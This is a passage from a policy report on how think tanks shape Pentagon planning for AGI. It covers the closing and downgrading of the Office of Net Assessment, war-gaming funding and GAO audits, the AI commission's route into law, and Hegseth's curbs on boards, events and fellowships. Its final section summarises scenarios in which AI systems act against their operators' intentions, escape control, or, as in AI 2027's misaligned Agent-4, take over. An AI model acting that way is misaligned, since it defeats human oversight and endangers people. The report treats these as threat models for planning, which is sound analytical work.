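The office had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). Over the decades it ran thousands of war games, often with the services or think tanks, and bought studies that other parts of the Pentagon were unlikely to pay for. For example, the Dupuy Institute, a small research group, had contracts with Marshall that included a 2003 study of Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese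 military doctrine, according to the institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025).

Marshall's influence depended on who was Secretary of Defense. Donald Rumsfeld relied on him heavily in the early 2000s for ideas about winning quickly with precision weapons and better surveillance. The office later championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept for war with China in which stealthy bombers and submarines would destroy China's long-range radar before a larger naval assault. When Jim Baker succeeded Marshall, the Secretary asked him in the Department of Defense's *Guidance* (2015) for "unfiltered insights even (or especially) when they challenge my present thinking". That assignment would have made the office a natural customer for a study of AGI.

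Some critics thought the office had ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of threats that might never arrive. This is not very persuasive, because the office's job was to study the long term and other offices were responsible for the current wars. Blaze Media's *Hegseth razing Pentagon think tank linked to Crossfire Hurricane* reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, had accused the office of "egregious waste, fraud and abuse". Blaze Media also charged that it had spent money on pet projects while neglecting its core duty. The Federalist's *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025) made a partisan complaint, attacking the office for hiring a man who had played a part in the investigation of links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia.

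Grassley's charge is harder to dismiss than the complaint about Iraq and Afghanistan. Much of the office's work was highly classified, and the political scientist Eliot Cohen wrote in 2019 that some of its products went to only one or two readers. Those studies may have been worth the money, but outsiders cannot check.

On 13 March 2025, Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment. His memo, obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025), directed that all employees be reassigned and cancelled related contracts. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said at the same time that the department would draw up a plan to rebuild the office in line with its strategic priorities.

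The closure drew protests. Yang (2025) warned in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that it would turn the Pentagon towards short-term concerns and raise the risk of miscalculation with China. In an essay on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), Andrew Krepinevich defended the office as a cheap source of contrarian analysis that had repeatedly reshaped American strategy. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, objected that the department was abolishing the office just as competition with China was starting to resemble the Cold War. These are informed opinions, but Krepinevich was defending his old employer, and Mahnken heads a defence think tank, the kind of organisation the office often worked with.

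The replacement was a smaller version of the same office. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, states that Hegseth restored it with a reduced budget, and cites a *Washington Post* article of 24 October 2025 whose headline says he restored and downgraded it. The size of the cut is uncertain. HigherGov, a commercial site that summarises budget documents, describes funding for the office's research as broadly steady in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, apart from a minor reduction. A budget line does not show how much the restored office spends on outside studies.

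Hegseth has since turned to other outsiders for advice about future wars. In 2026 he announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study led by SpaceX founder Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The details come from *Мъск поема ключова роля в Пентагона след рязък завой на Хегсет*, a Bulgarian article on Vesti.bg that relays Politico's reporting. Hegseth said the project would identify capabilities the military must master and would not develop new strategies or policies. He did not present it as a successor to the Office of Net Assessment. It raises the same worry as the aerospace company's game, because Musk and Luckey both run companies that sell to the Pentagon.

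### Robert Work's attempt to organise war gaming

In February 2015 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote in a memo that the military's ability to conduct war games had "atrophied", as Gordon recounts. Work wanted the department to hold more games, tie them more closely to senior leaders' decisions, and draw on the expertise of commercial and defence companies. A second memo, in May, set out how to proceed. The department then created a fund, a repository and a coordinating group, all of which the Joint Staff manages.

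The Wargaming Incentive Fund has received $10 million a year to pay for games on subjects that matter to senior leaders. Offices apply for money, and about half the requests succeed. Most awards are between $200,000 and $500,000, a rough guide to what a serious game costs. According to GAO, 60 per cent of the fund, or about $6 million a year, went to contracts with several FFRDCs to design and run games. The rest covered other costs, such as travel.

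The Wargaming Repository was supposed to show the whole department which games its offices were running, but it has worked less well than the fund. Only offices that take money from the fund have to submit information about their games. Some of the others don't, because they find the repository hard to use and short of useful entries. It also can't hold the most sensitive games, because it only accepts material classified up to "secret". Several service officials told GAO's auditors they had never heard of the repository, and others wrongly believed that the Joint Staff had stopped maintaining it.

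The coordinating group, the Defense Wargaming Alignment Group, holds a voluntary monthly conference call at the secret level. Officials from some services and commands said they took part less because the calls were mostly about the fund and they were unlikely to get any of its money.

### The 2023 review and its aftermath

GAO's 2023 review was the most thorough public look at how this system worked. The auditors collected information from more than 50 organisations, including RAND, IDA and CNA, and observed two service games. They found that the Pentagon wanted more games than it could run. The Naval War College could meet only about 40 per cent of the demand for its games, and eight of the eleven combatant commands said they lacked the resources for the games they needed.

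The commands had filled the gap in different ways. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, used its own staff for nearly all its games. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, relied almost exclusively on FFRDCs and contractors. Outsiders therefore have much more opportunity to influence games about China than games about nuclear war, at least within the commands. But the department had never formally assessed the risks of relying on outsiders, and the Joint Staff had no regular system for grading their work.

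GAO made ten recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. By GAO's latest account, the department has carried out three. Most entries in that account are current as of December 2025.

| No. | What GAO recommended | What the department said or did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess the use of inside and outside game providers | Said the National Defense University would do an independent assessment | Open |
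| 2 | Deal with any risks that the assessment finds | Promised to start in 2024, after the assessment | Open |
| 3 | Adopt a department-wide approach to sharing game data | Paid IDA for a study of how to manage the information | Open |
| 4 | Choose an organisation to keep a master calendar of games | Said it would decide after the IDA study | Open |
| 5 | Require offices to report their planned games | Said it would write guidance after choosing the lead organisation | Open |
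| 6 | Army: weigh standard training and qualifications for gamers | Planned a formal skill code and more courses, if money allowed | Open |
| 7 | Navy: do the same | Set qualifications in 2023 and developed a two-week course in 2026 | Implemented |
| 8 | Marine Corps: do the same | Said its new gaming centre would standardise training | Open |
| 9 | Air Force: do the same | Set education and certification requirements | Implemented |
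| 10 | Space Force: do the same | Set education requirements | Implemented |

All three finished items are about training. The department has made no visible progress on the recommendations that would help it track who runs its games, what those games found and which ones are coming up. It had not told GAO whether the National Defense University completed its assessment or what became of the IDA study. The choice of reviewers is also a little awkward, because the university runs games for Pentagon sponsors and so is assessing the kind of work it does itself, while IDA is one of the outside centres whose work the department struggles to track.

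The Pentagon has no central gaming authority, so any of dozens of offices could sponsor a think tank's AGI scenario. But when one office runs a good game, other offices may not hear about it.

### Has the department commissioned a game about AGI?

There is little public information about whether the Pentagon has commissioned games about AGI. GAO's review describes commissioned games on Pacific logistics, the defence of NATO, space and the Army's operations after 2035, but none about AGI. This is only weak evidence that such games did not exist, because GAO did not try to list every game and its spending data stop at fiscal year 2021, before the release of ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject.

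RAND's AGI exercises do not show how the Pentagon commissions outside games either, because RAND initiated them. An official can take part in a think tank's exercise even if their office neither requested nor paid for it. Better evidence of a commission would be a task order, an award from the incentive fund, or a report whose funding statement names a Pentagon sponsor.

Classification could hide all three, because outsiders cannot search a secret repository. A sponsor that paid from its own budget would not have had to enter the game there anyway. If the Office of Net Assessment had bought a study of AGI before March 2025, the report might have gone to a couple of people and stayed in a safe. But secrecy varies across the department. The Marine Corps has said it will publish an unclassified version of each service-level game report within 90 days, so finding no report from the Marines would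 be stronger evidence that no such game took place than finding none from Cyber Command or an intelligence agency.

The department's handling of climate change suggests one way it could commission AGI games. In fiscal year 2022 the incentive fund received an extra $3 million for games on climate. Joint Staff officials told GAO that the money was particularly useful because climate change does not fit the traditional roles of defence organisations and has no clear place in buying weapons, budgeting or planning for combat. Much the same is true of AGI. The Pentagon could easily afford an extra few million dollars for AGI games, and GAO's account of the climate money shows that such a decision can become public even when the games stay secret.

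## How do ideas reach planners without a contract?

A think tank can reach planners without a Pentagon contract by publishing a report, briefing an office, inviting officials to play in a game or hosting a military officer for a year. Its staff can take government jobs or sit on advisory boards, and a few serve on commissions whose proposals Congress turns into law. Contract work starts with a sponsor's question, but most of these routes let outsiders raise subjects nobody in the Pentagon has asked about. These routes are especially important for AGI because there is little sign that any Pentagon office has paid for a game about it.

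Defense Secretary Hegseth narrowed several of these routes in 2025 and 2026. The reasons he gave had little to do with AI.

### Reports, briefings and games

It is hard to trace who has read a published report, because readers don't have to disclose it, but briefings sometimes leave a record. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued for the records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised Congress and the president from 2018 to 2021. According to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), EPIC received several presentations prepared by outside groups. One treated AI policy as a direct competition with China and argued that the United States was adopting AI too slowly.

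The commission later made much the same argument. Winters, then EPIC's counsel, says the presentations informed its report, and they may have. But Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the commission, had often made the point about China himself, so the presenters may have been telling him what he already believed. Other briefings could also have influenced the report. In NSCAI's *Final Report*, its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, wrote that the commission had received "countless briefings", some of them classified.

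A game takes more of an official's time than a briefing does, and it requires the official to make decisions instead of just listening. For example, members of Congress were among the players in the Taiwan games that CSIS and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran. The mix of players matters for any game, including RAND's on AGI, because serving officials can use what they learned right away, while former officials have to persuade someone still in office.

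### Fellows and job moves

Each year the armed services send some of their more senior officers to a war college, while a few spend the year at a university or think tank on a Senior Service College fellowship. CSIS had four of these places, according to a list attached to the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026). The officer gets to know the think tank's people and arguments, and gives them a contact who understands how a military staff works. When the year ends, the officer may go to a command that writes war plans. The contact could last for the rest of a career, but its effect on any particular plan is almost impossible to trace.

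Staff also move permanently, or at least until the next election. Michèle Flournoy co-founded CNAS and then became Under Secretary of Defense for Policy in the Obama administration. By 2021 she was chairing the CNAS board, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. As under secretary she oversaw the very planning guidance that think tanks hope to influence. Robert Work, who as deputy secretary had tried to organise the Pentagon's war games, became a senior fellow at CNAS after leaving office. (Private donors also pay for some fellows who work inside Congress and federal agencies.)

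Presidents choose officials partly because they already like those officials' views, and Flournoy would presumably have held most of hers without CNAS, so a job move like hers does not prove influence. Stronger evidence would be a scenario or proposal that began at the think tank and later appeared in guidance that its former employee signed.

### Advisory boards

Advisory boards give outsiders an official way to make recommendations. The Defense Innovation Board, which the Pentagon set up in 2016, brought in leaders from technology and finance, and Schmidt chaired it until 2020. The board drafted ethical principles for the military's development and use of AI, which the Pentagon later adopted. The department also followed the board's advice to move to large-scale cloud computing, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts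 research funding* (2026).

A group of outsiders wrote a text about AI and the Pentagon made it policy, which is much better evidence of influence than a guest list. But the principles cover how the military should build and use AI, not which futures planners should prepare for. Also, the board's best-known members were business people rather than think-tank scholars.

The Defense Policy Board had more of the usual think-tank and foreign-policy figures. Its members in early 2025 included Flournoy, Eric Edelman and Susan Rice, who had held senior posts under three Democratic presidents, according to *Advisers Purged at Pentagon* (Caldwell, 2025). Their advice would have been closer to the department's strategy, but much less of it is public.

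### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. The NDAA sets US defence policy, and because Congress passes one every year, it is a good place to put smaller proposals that would not pass as separate bills.

Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members. Schmidt was the chair and Work was his deputy. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* names the others, who included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022. Government departments lent the commission civilian and military staff, so some Pentagon staff helped draft advice for their own department.

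#### From a proposal to a law

Unlike most commissions, which report at the end, NSCAI sent Congress recommendations as it went along, in time for each year's defence bill. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included proposals on research spending, the AI workforce and cooperation with allies. An appendix contained legislative language that a congressional committee could put straight into a bill. A year later, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that they had again drafted bills, and also executive orders, so that Congress and the president could act quickly.

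Proposals already written as legislation saved Congress a lot of work. A committee member who liked one only had to sponsor the text and win a vote, without asking staff to turn policy advice into a bill.

The commission said that more than 19 of its recommendations were in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, as Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, reported. That is the commission's own count, and it had every reason to count generously. There is independent support for the general claim. A supporter of the bill told the House in December 2020 that it implemented a number of provisions from a body led by Schmidt and Work, according to the Congressional Record (2020). (The speaker called it a "defense policy board", which it was not.)

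The figure for fiscal year 2022 is less certain. Two members of the House Armed Services Committee, the Democrat Jim Langevin and the Republican Elise Stefanik, got nearly a dozen amendments based on NSCAI's proposals into their committee's bill. The amendments included readiness goals for AI and a review of new ways to write contracts, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text, and provisions often disappear or change at that stage. A combined total of about thirty for the two years would therefore include provisions that were still in draft.

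Section 247 of the final law for 2022 required the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress whether the Pentagon intended to implement each recommendation in NSCAI's final report that concerned it. If so, he had to provide a plan, and if not, a justification. He also had to report to Congress and brief it at least once a year for fiscal years 2022 and 2023. These details come from *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Officials usually don't have to respond to an ordinary think tank's reports.

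Section 226 of the same law dealt more directly with the Pentagon's planning. It directed the department to set objectives, with measures of progress, for using AI in areas that included exercises and war games. That could lead a military service to use AI in running its games, but it did not require anyone to play a game about what happens when AI becomes much more capable.

#### How much did the commission change?

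NSCAI's record looks good, but it is hard to compare fairly with those of other commissions. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created at about the same time to study cyber defence, got 25 of its 52 legislative recommendations into the NDAA for 2021, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The foundation called this result extraordinary and said that commissions not created after a disaster usually see about 31 per cent of their recommendations adopted in full (FDD, 2020). NSCAI's figure of "more than 19" comes without a total, so it doesn't give a success rate. Recommendations also differ enormously in size, and these counts treat a new training course the same as a new agency.

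Congress was slower to act on the commission's larger proposals. In 2021 the commission recommended raising government spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and creating a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president. Its former executive director was still asking for both in 2023, in the *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* for a Senate forum on AI. A commentator at CNAS (2021) called the 2022 law a solid first step but wanted stronger measures to recruit talent and more money for research infrastructure.

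Even so, this is the best-documented case of outsiders changing what the law requires of the Pentagon on AI. The commission wrote the text, members of Congress named it as their source, and provisions became law within months. It is less clear what would have happened without the commission. Congress created it because enough members already wanted the government to do more about AI, and some of them would surely have sponsored other proposals. The commission probably affected the details and speed of the legislation more than its general direction.

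The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) mostly pushed for faster adoption of AI. In their testimony, Schmidt and his colleagues asked for a military that was ready to use AI by 2025. They did not mention AGI, but they did ask the government to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. NSCAI is a limited precedent for AGI planning because it mainly asked the Pentagon to do more of what many people there already wanted. A request to prepare for AI that escapes its operators' control would have fewer supporters there.

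EPIC objected to who gave the advice. Several commissioners were executives of companies that compete for defence contracts and stood to gain from the spending they recommended. Schmidt was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. The commission refused to open its meetings and records to the public until a court ordered it to. None of this makes the recommendations wrong, and a commission on AI with nobody from the AI industry would have been poorly informed. But the secrecy was hard to defend, because the public had an interest in checking whether the conflicts had affected the advice.

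### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021), or SCSP, which would make recommendations on AI and other emerging technologies. A fund belonging to Schmidt and his wife paid for it. Bajraktari became SCSP's chief executive, and other commission staff moved with him. Work and Flournoy joined its board of advisers, along with Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser to Donald Trump, and Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee.

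SCSP's founders modelled it on a private study group that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. Both men later held high office in government. Bajraktari told the Senate forum that SCSP was carrying forward the commission's mission and work.

SCSP's legal status is very different from NSCAI's. Congress gave NSCAI its task and later required the Pentagon to respond to it, while SCSP chose its own task and no official has to respond. SCSP also isn't covered by the open-records law that EPIC used against NSCAI. Its spokesperson said that lawyers would watch closely for conflicts of interest, but those lawyers work for SCSP, and outsiders can't check what they find.

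SCSP kept good access to Congress. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young spoke at its 2023 summit, and Bajraktari credited all four with leading the Senate's efforts to act on NSCAI's proposals. *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025) uses SCSP's large AI exhibition in Washington to illustrate the industry's growing presence in the capital. These events are evidence of access, but to match the commission's record, SCSP would need one of its own proposals to appear in a law or a plan.

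### How the routes narrowed

#### The boards

Hegseth began with the advisory boards. In a memo dated 23 April, he ended the service of every member of the boards that the department had just spent 45 days reviewing, writing that it needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes" (Department of Defense, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, 2025). The order left the boards in place but removed their members, including Flournoy, Rice and Edelman. It did not apply to boards whose members the president or Congress appoints (Maher, *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*, 2025).

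The Intercept (2025) pointed out that the dismissals came after a staff member whom Hegseth had fired criticised the Defense Policy Board on Tucker Carlson's show. The timing suggests a link, but the review had begun in March, so the interview can't have been the original reason.

There was also a precedent in early 2021, when Lloyd Austin, Joe Biden's Defense Secretary, removed the members of 31 of the department's 42 advisory panels. A defence official said Austin was reacting to the previous acting secretary, who had replaced dozens of members between Trump's election defeat and Biden's inauguration (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). One of those late appointees was Newt Gingrich, who now helps to lead Hegseth's Project Meridian. It is therefore almost normal for a new administration to clear out the boards, and a think tank can't count on keeping a seat for longer than four years.

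On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved a merger of the Defense Innovation Board with the much older Defense Science Board, which had produced reports on subjects such as weapons testing. In *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), the Department of War gave speed and clarity as its reasons and complained about overlapping groups that delay results. The new board advises the secretary, his under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and by late May it had 33 appointments. In announcing them, the department promised coherent guidance in place of "competing recommendations". That is an advantage if the guidance is good, but the department now has one fewer group of outsiders who might point out bad guidance.

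#### The events

In July 2025, the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a prominent annual conference, the day before it opened. Chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the forum's values did not align with the department's, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon pulls speakers from Aspen Security Forum day before event* (2025).

A much wider halt followed on 24 July, when an email told staff that the department had suspended participation in all think-tank and research events "until further notice", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2025), which relayed reporting by Politico. The department's spokespeople described a narrower policy. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) reported Parnell's statement that the public affairs office would vet every event to which defence officials were invited. Kingsley Wilson,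 the press secretary, wrote that no official would attend events held by "America last" organisations that promote globalism and hate Trump, as quoted in Military.com's *Pentagon Wants to Ban Officials from Participating in Forums Deemed Anti-Trump* (2025).

These statements are not entirely consistent. The email stopped all attendance for an unspecified time, Parnell promised case-by-case decisions, and Wilson had apparently already decided against some of the hosts. The halt applied only to attendance, so officials could still read think tanks' reports, and the department's contracts with research centres continued.

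A private tabletop exercise is harder to classify. It does not raise the worry Parnell described, about publicly lending the department's name to others, but an exercise at a think tank is a "research event" on any ordinary reading of the email. A cautious official invited to an AGI exercise that summer would probably have declined, or at least asked permission.

The email had no end date, but a later restriction suggests that attendance has partly resumed. In November 2026, *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops* (Slayton, 2026) reported on a classified memo in which Hegseth limited attendance at conferences and think-tank events alongside Canadian personnel. Such a rule would have little point if American personnel were still staying away from all think-tank events.

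#### The fellowships

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth signed the memo that cancelled 93 Senior Service College fellowships at 22 institutions. Only 15 of the fellowships were at think tanks. CSIS lost its four; New America, the Brookings Institution, the Atlantic Council, CNAS and the Council on Foreign Relations lost two each; and the Stimson Center lost one. The other 78 were at universities, including 21 at Harvard, 11 in a Johns Hopkins programme for the Space Force and six at Georgetown, where the Center for Security and Emerging Technology is based.

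RAND is not among the seven think tanks on the list. The memo does not explain why, so the omission is not necessarily an endorsement.

The cut starts with the 2026–27 academic year, and officers already enrolled could finish. In a video the same day, Hegseth announced the "complete and immediate cancellation" of all attendance at universities such as Princeton and MIT, but the memo covered only one type of fellowship, as Blackman (2026) pointed out in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ’03 Axes Military Fellowship at ‘Elite Colleges’*. (Harvard also lost its other military fellowships and certificate courses, under a separate decision.) Reporters also overstated the memo when they wrote that the Pentagon was cutting ties with the think tanks. The memo does not cancel any research contracts, stop officials from talking to the seven organisations or forbid anyone to use their work.

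### Hegseth's reasons and the critics' reply

Hegseth wrote in the memo that the department would no longer invest in institutions that fail to sharpen leaders' warfighting skills or that undermine American values. In the video, he more bluntly accused the institutions of "wicked ideologies" and of indoctrinating service members, according to The New York Times' *Pentagon to cut ties with top universities and think tanks*. Parnell (2026) was more measured in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell*, saying that many of the fellowships diminished critical thinking, had significant involvement with adversaries or lacked rigour.

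The memo makes no finding against any individual institution. It doesn't say which of the seven think tanks had ties to an adversary or what an officer learned there that did harm, so the charge is impossible to check. Some of its concerns are reasonable, though. A military officer who spends a year among people who mostly agree with each other could adopt a think tank's assumptions without noticing, and the Pentagon is entitled to ask what it gets for the places it pays for.

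Critics replied that the department was cutting itself off from research it says it needs. Carrie Lee, who used to teach at a senior service school, told NOTUS that the Pentagon was isolating itself from a major source of American research just as it was embracing AI. Her argument is strong for Carnegie Mellon, which lost five places. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center is based there, as NDTV noted, although the memo does not close it. Her argument is weaker for the think tanks, because they don't build AI systems and officers can read their reports from anywhere.

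The think tanks mostly lose the chance to get to know officers. Fifteen a year would be 150 over a decade, and some of them would have gone on to jobs where they could decide whether a scenario was considered.

### Who gained from the restrictions?

The orders show what closed. Any account of who gained has to be inferred from them, and the inferences below vary in strength.

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argued in *The Pentagon’s Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance* that the halt on events reshuffled influence based largely on loyalty. Wilson's statement supports this, since she objected to particular organisations and not to think tanks in general. A think tank friendly to the administration would presumably pass the vetting more easily. The Pentagon's criteria for its 21 possible new fellowship partners also support the argument, since they include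 "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". None of the 21 is an independent think tank, so officers would go mainly to universities and the Pentagon's own centres. An organisation that wanted to host officers again would have a reason to soften its criticism, though this is a guess about incentives and not an observed change.

RAND probably gained relative to CSIS and CNAS, because the fellowship cuts did not include it and none of these orders affected the agreements under which it runs research centres for the Pentagon. But the July email, as reported, covered all think-tank events and made no exception for RAND. RAND runs its AGI exercises outside those agreements, so its advantage in that work may be smaller than it looks. CNAS seems to have lost the most, because it lost its fellows and a link to the Defense Policy Board through Flournoy.

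Technology companies may have gained influence too. Project Meridian put Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey in charge of advice about future military capabilities, the kind of advice earlier secretaries often sought from think tanks. One appointment does not prove that companies have replaced think tanks as advisers, and executives like Schmidt already had plenty of influence through the boards.

Hegseth's orders affected the route through Congress least. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, including one that created a Pentagon committee on AI's future, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A commission on biotechnology also got many of its recommendations into that law, according to With Honor, a group that worked with the commission. So NSCAI's method still works. It would make sense for a think tank with fewer contacts in the Pentagon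 to spend more time on congressional staff, who can write requirements that the department has to follow whatever its secretary thinks of the source.

The most likely effect on games is a change in who plays. Organisers who can't get serving defence officials can still invite retired ones, along with people from Congress and other agencies. The discussion might be just as good, and perhaps franker, but fewer of the players would go back to work at the Pentagon afterwards.

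## Which AGI futures do think tanks ask planners to prepare for?

A war game about AGI needs a scenario, and American researchers have written many since early 2025, as lists of dangers, stories with specific dates, and strategies. They mostly agree that AGI is plausible enough to plan for. They disagree about how fast it will arrive, whether the first country to build it would gain a lasting lead, whether China is the main danger, and whether people could lose control of the systems. Most of their advice follows from their assumptions on these four points, so a Pentagon office that uses one of their scenarios may also adopt the policy those assumptions support.

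### Five problems and eight futures

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out five problems that AGI could create for national security:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive military advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't retaliate.
2. Shifts of power: even without a wonder weapon, AGI could change economies and armed forces enough to alter the balance between countries.
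3. Weapons of mass destruction in non-experts' hands: an AI system could talk an amateur through work that only a specialist can do today, such as making a dangerous pathogen.
4. Artificial entities with agency: people might hand over so much to AI systems that they could no longer direct them, or the systems might act against their operators' intentions.
5. Instability: countries might race, misread each other and even go to war over AGI, whether or not anyone ever builds it.

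In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) presented the five problems to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. This is a good example for planners because they can see the problem for cyber defence without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

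Mitre stressed in a talk that June that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, if the United States rushed to build AGI so that China didn't get a wonder weapon first, it would have less time for testing, which would raise the chance of losing control. The list doesn't rank the problems or give them probabilities, and a budget office would need something like that before it could divide money among them.

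*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, another RAND report, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible worlds, arranged by how centralised AGI development is and by the geopolitical outcome. Centralisation matters a lot to planners because officials know which sites to guard and which people to call when a few companies or one government project build AGI. If hundreds of groups can build it, guarding a few sites achieves little, and the danger from amateurs grows.

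Pentagon analysts used to need a year or two to work out the forces for one approved scenario, so eight worlds are too many to study in detail. It is more useful for an office to write a plan for the future it thinks most likely and then check how badly that plan would fail in the other seven.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

The best-known scenario with dates, *AI 2027*, comes from outside the defence world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. China steals one of the models and races to catch up. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. From there the story has two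 endings. In one, the company presses on for fear of China, and AI systems eventually take over and kill nearly everyone. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds more carefully.

Nearly everything in the *AI 2027* scenario depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The loop can turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and it leaves the government very little time to react. Without it, the scenario would describe an ordinary competition between two countries over a valuable technology.

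In early 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the others to be on schedule. At that pace, an event that the story places in October 2027, thirty months after publication, would happen in early 2029. This is a crude extrapolation, because the loop is supposed to change the pace. The authors had also said from the start that 2027 was their most likely year and that AGI could well take longer. The grade is therefore stronger evidence against the dates than against the mechanism, which it was probably too early to test in 2025.

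*AI 2027* has one dominant American company, OpenBrain, but at the start of 2026 AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for the lead. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, each only a month behind. That makes a big difference to a crisis plan. A president can ask one chief executive to stop, but when three companies are this close, each has a reason to keep going unless the others stop too.

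### The argument for contingency plans

In the essay *Riding the Coming Wave*, Predd argues that the government should write contingency plans for AGI because it will probably make its AGI policy in crises. He has a point, since officials rarely take costly action on disputed forecasts, and AGI forecasts are highly disputed. Officials usually wait until something alarming happens, then choose from whatever options are ready. Without a plan, they would have to settle who has legal authority over an AI company while trying to find out what its model had done.

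Another RAND essay contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which gave strategists time to adapt. Its author doubts that AGI will do the same. The United States spent much of the 1950s and 1960s working out what its nuclear weapons were for, and made some frightening mistakes along the way. If AI advances as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, the equivalent period could be shorter than one Pentagon budget cycle.

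Such plans would need observable triggers, since *On the Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd) calls the threshold to AGI itself "potentially unknowable". Separate plans could cover the theft of a leading model, an AI system that spreads outside its owner's control, and a rival's AI that starts breaking into military networks faster than defenders can respond. RAND builds its exercises around such events, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each one as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a future with transformative AI.

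Planners will probably prepare for the wrong event, at least in the details, as sceptics can fairly object. But a dozen plans at the level of a commander's estimate, the least detailed kind, would take very little effort. Much of the work would also carry over between crises, since in any of them someone would have to find the data centres involved and contact the people who run them.

A more serious worry is that planning makes an option easier to choose. Preparing a bombing campaign against North Vietnam in 1964 may have had that effect. The risk is small for a plan to evacuate a data centre but large for a plan to attack one in China.

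### Racing, riding out and outlasting

Many people in Washington simply want to stay ahead of China. Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee on competition with China that Chinese frontier AI was about seven months behind America's, and described a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject agreements to limit AI and stress how much AI could amplify a state's power. On this view, planners should focus on protecting the American lead and getting AI into the armed forces quickly. Others think the word "race" is part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) cautions against treating AGI as a simple race and favours early precautionary planning.

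Two RAND strategies from 2026 focus instead on how the United States can come through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever gets there first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on Cold War deterrence. Once each superpower had enough missiles that could survive, or ride out, a surprise attack, neither had much to gain from striking first, and a crisis became less likely to turn into a war. To bring similar stability to AGI, Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change.

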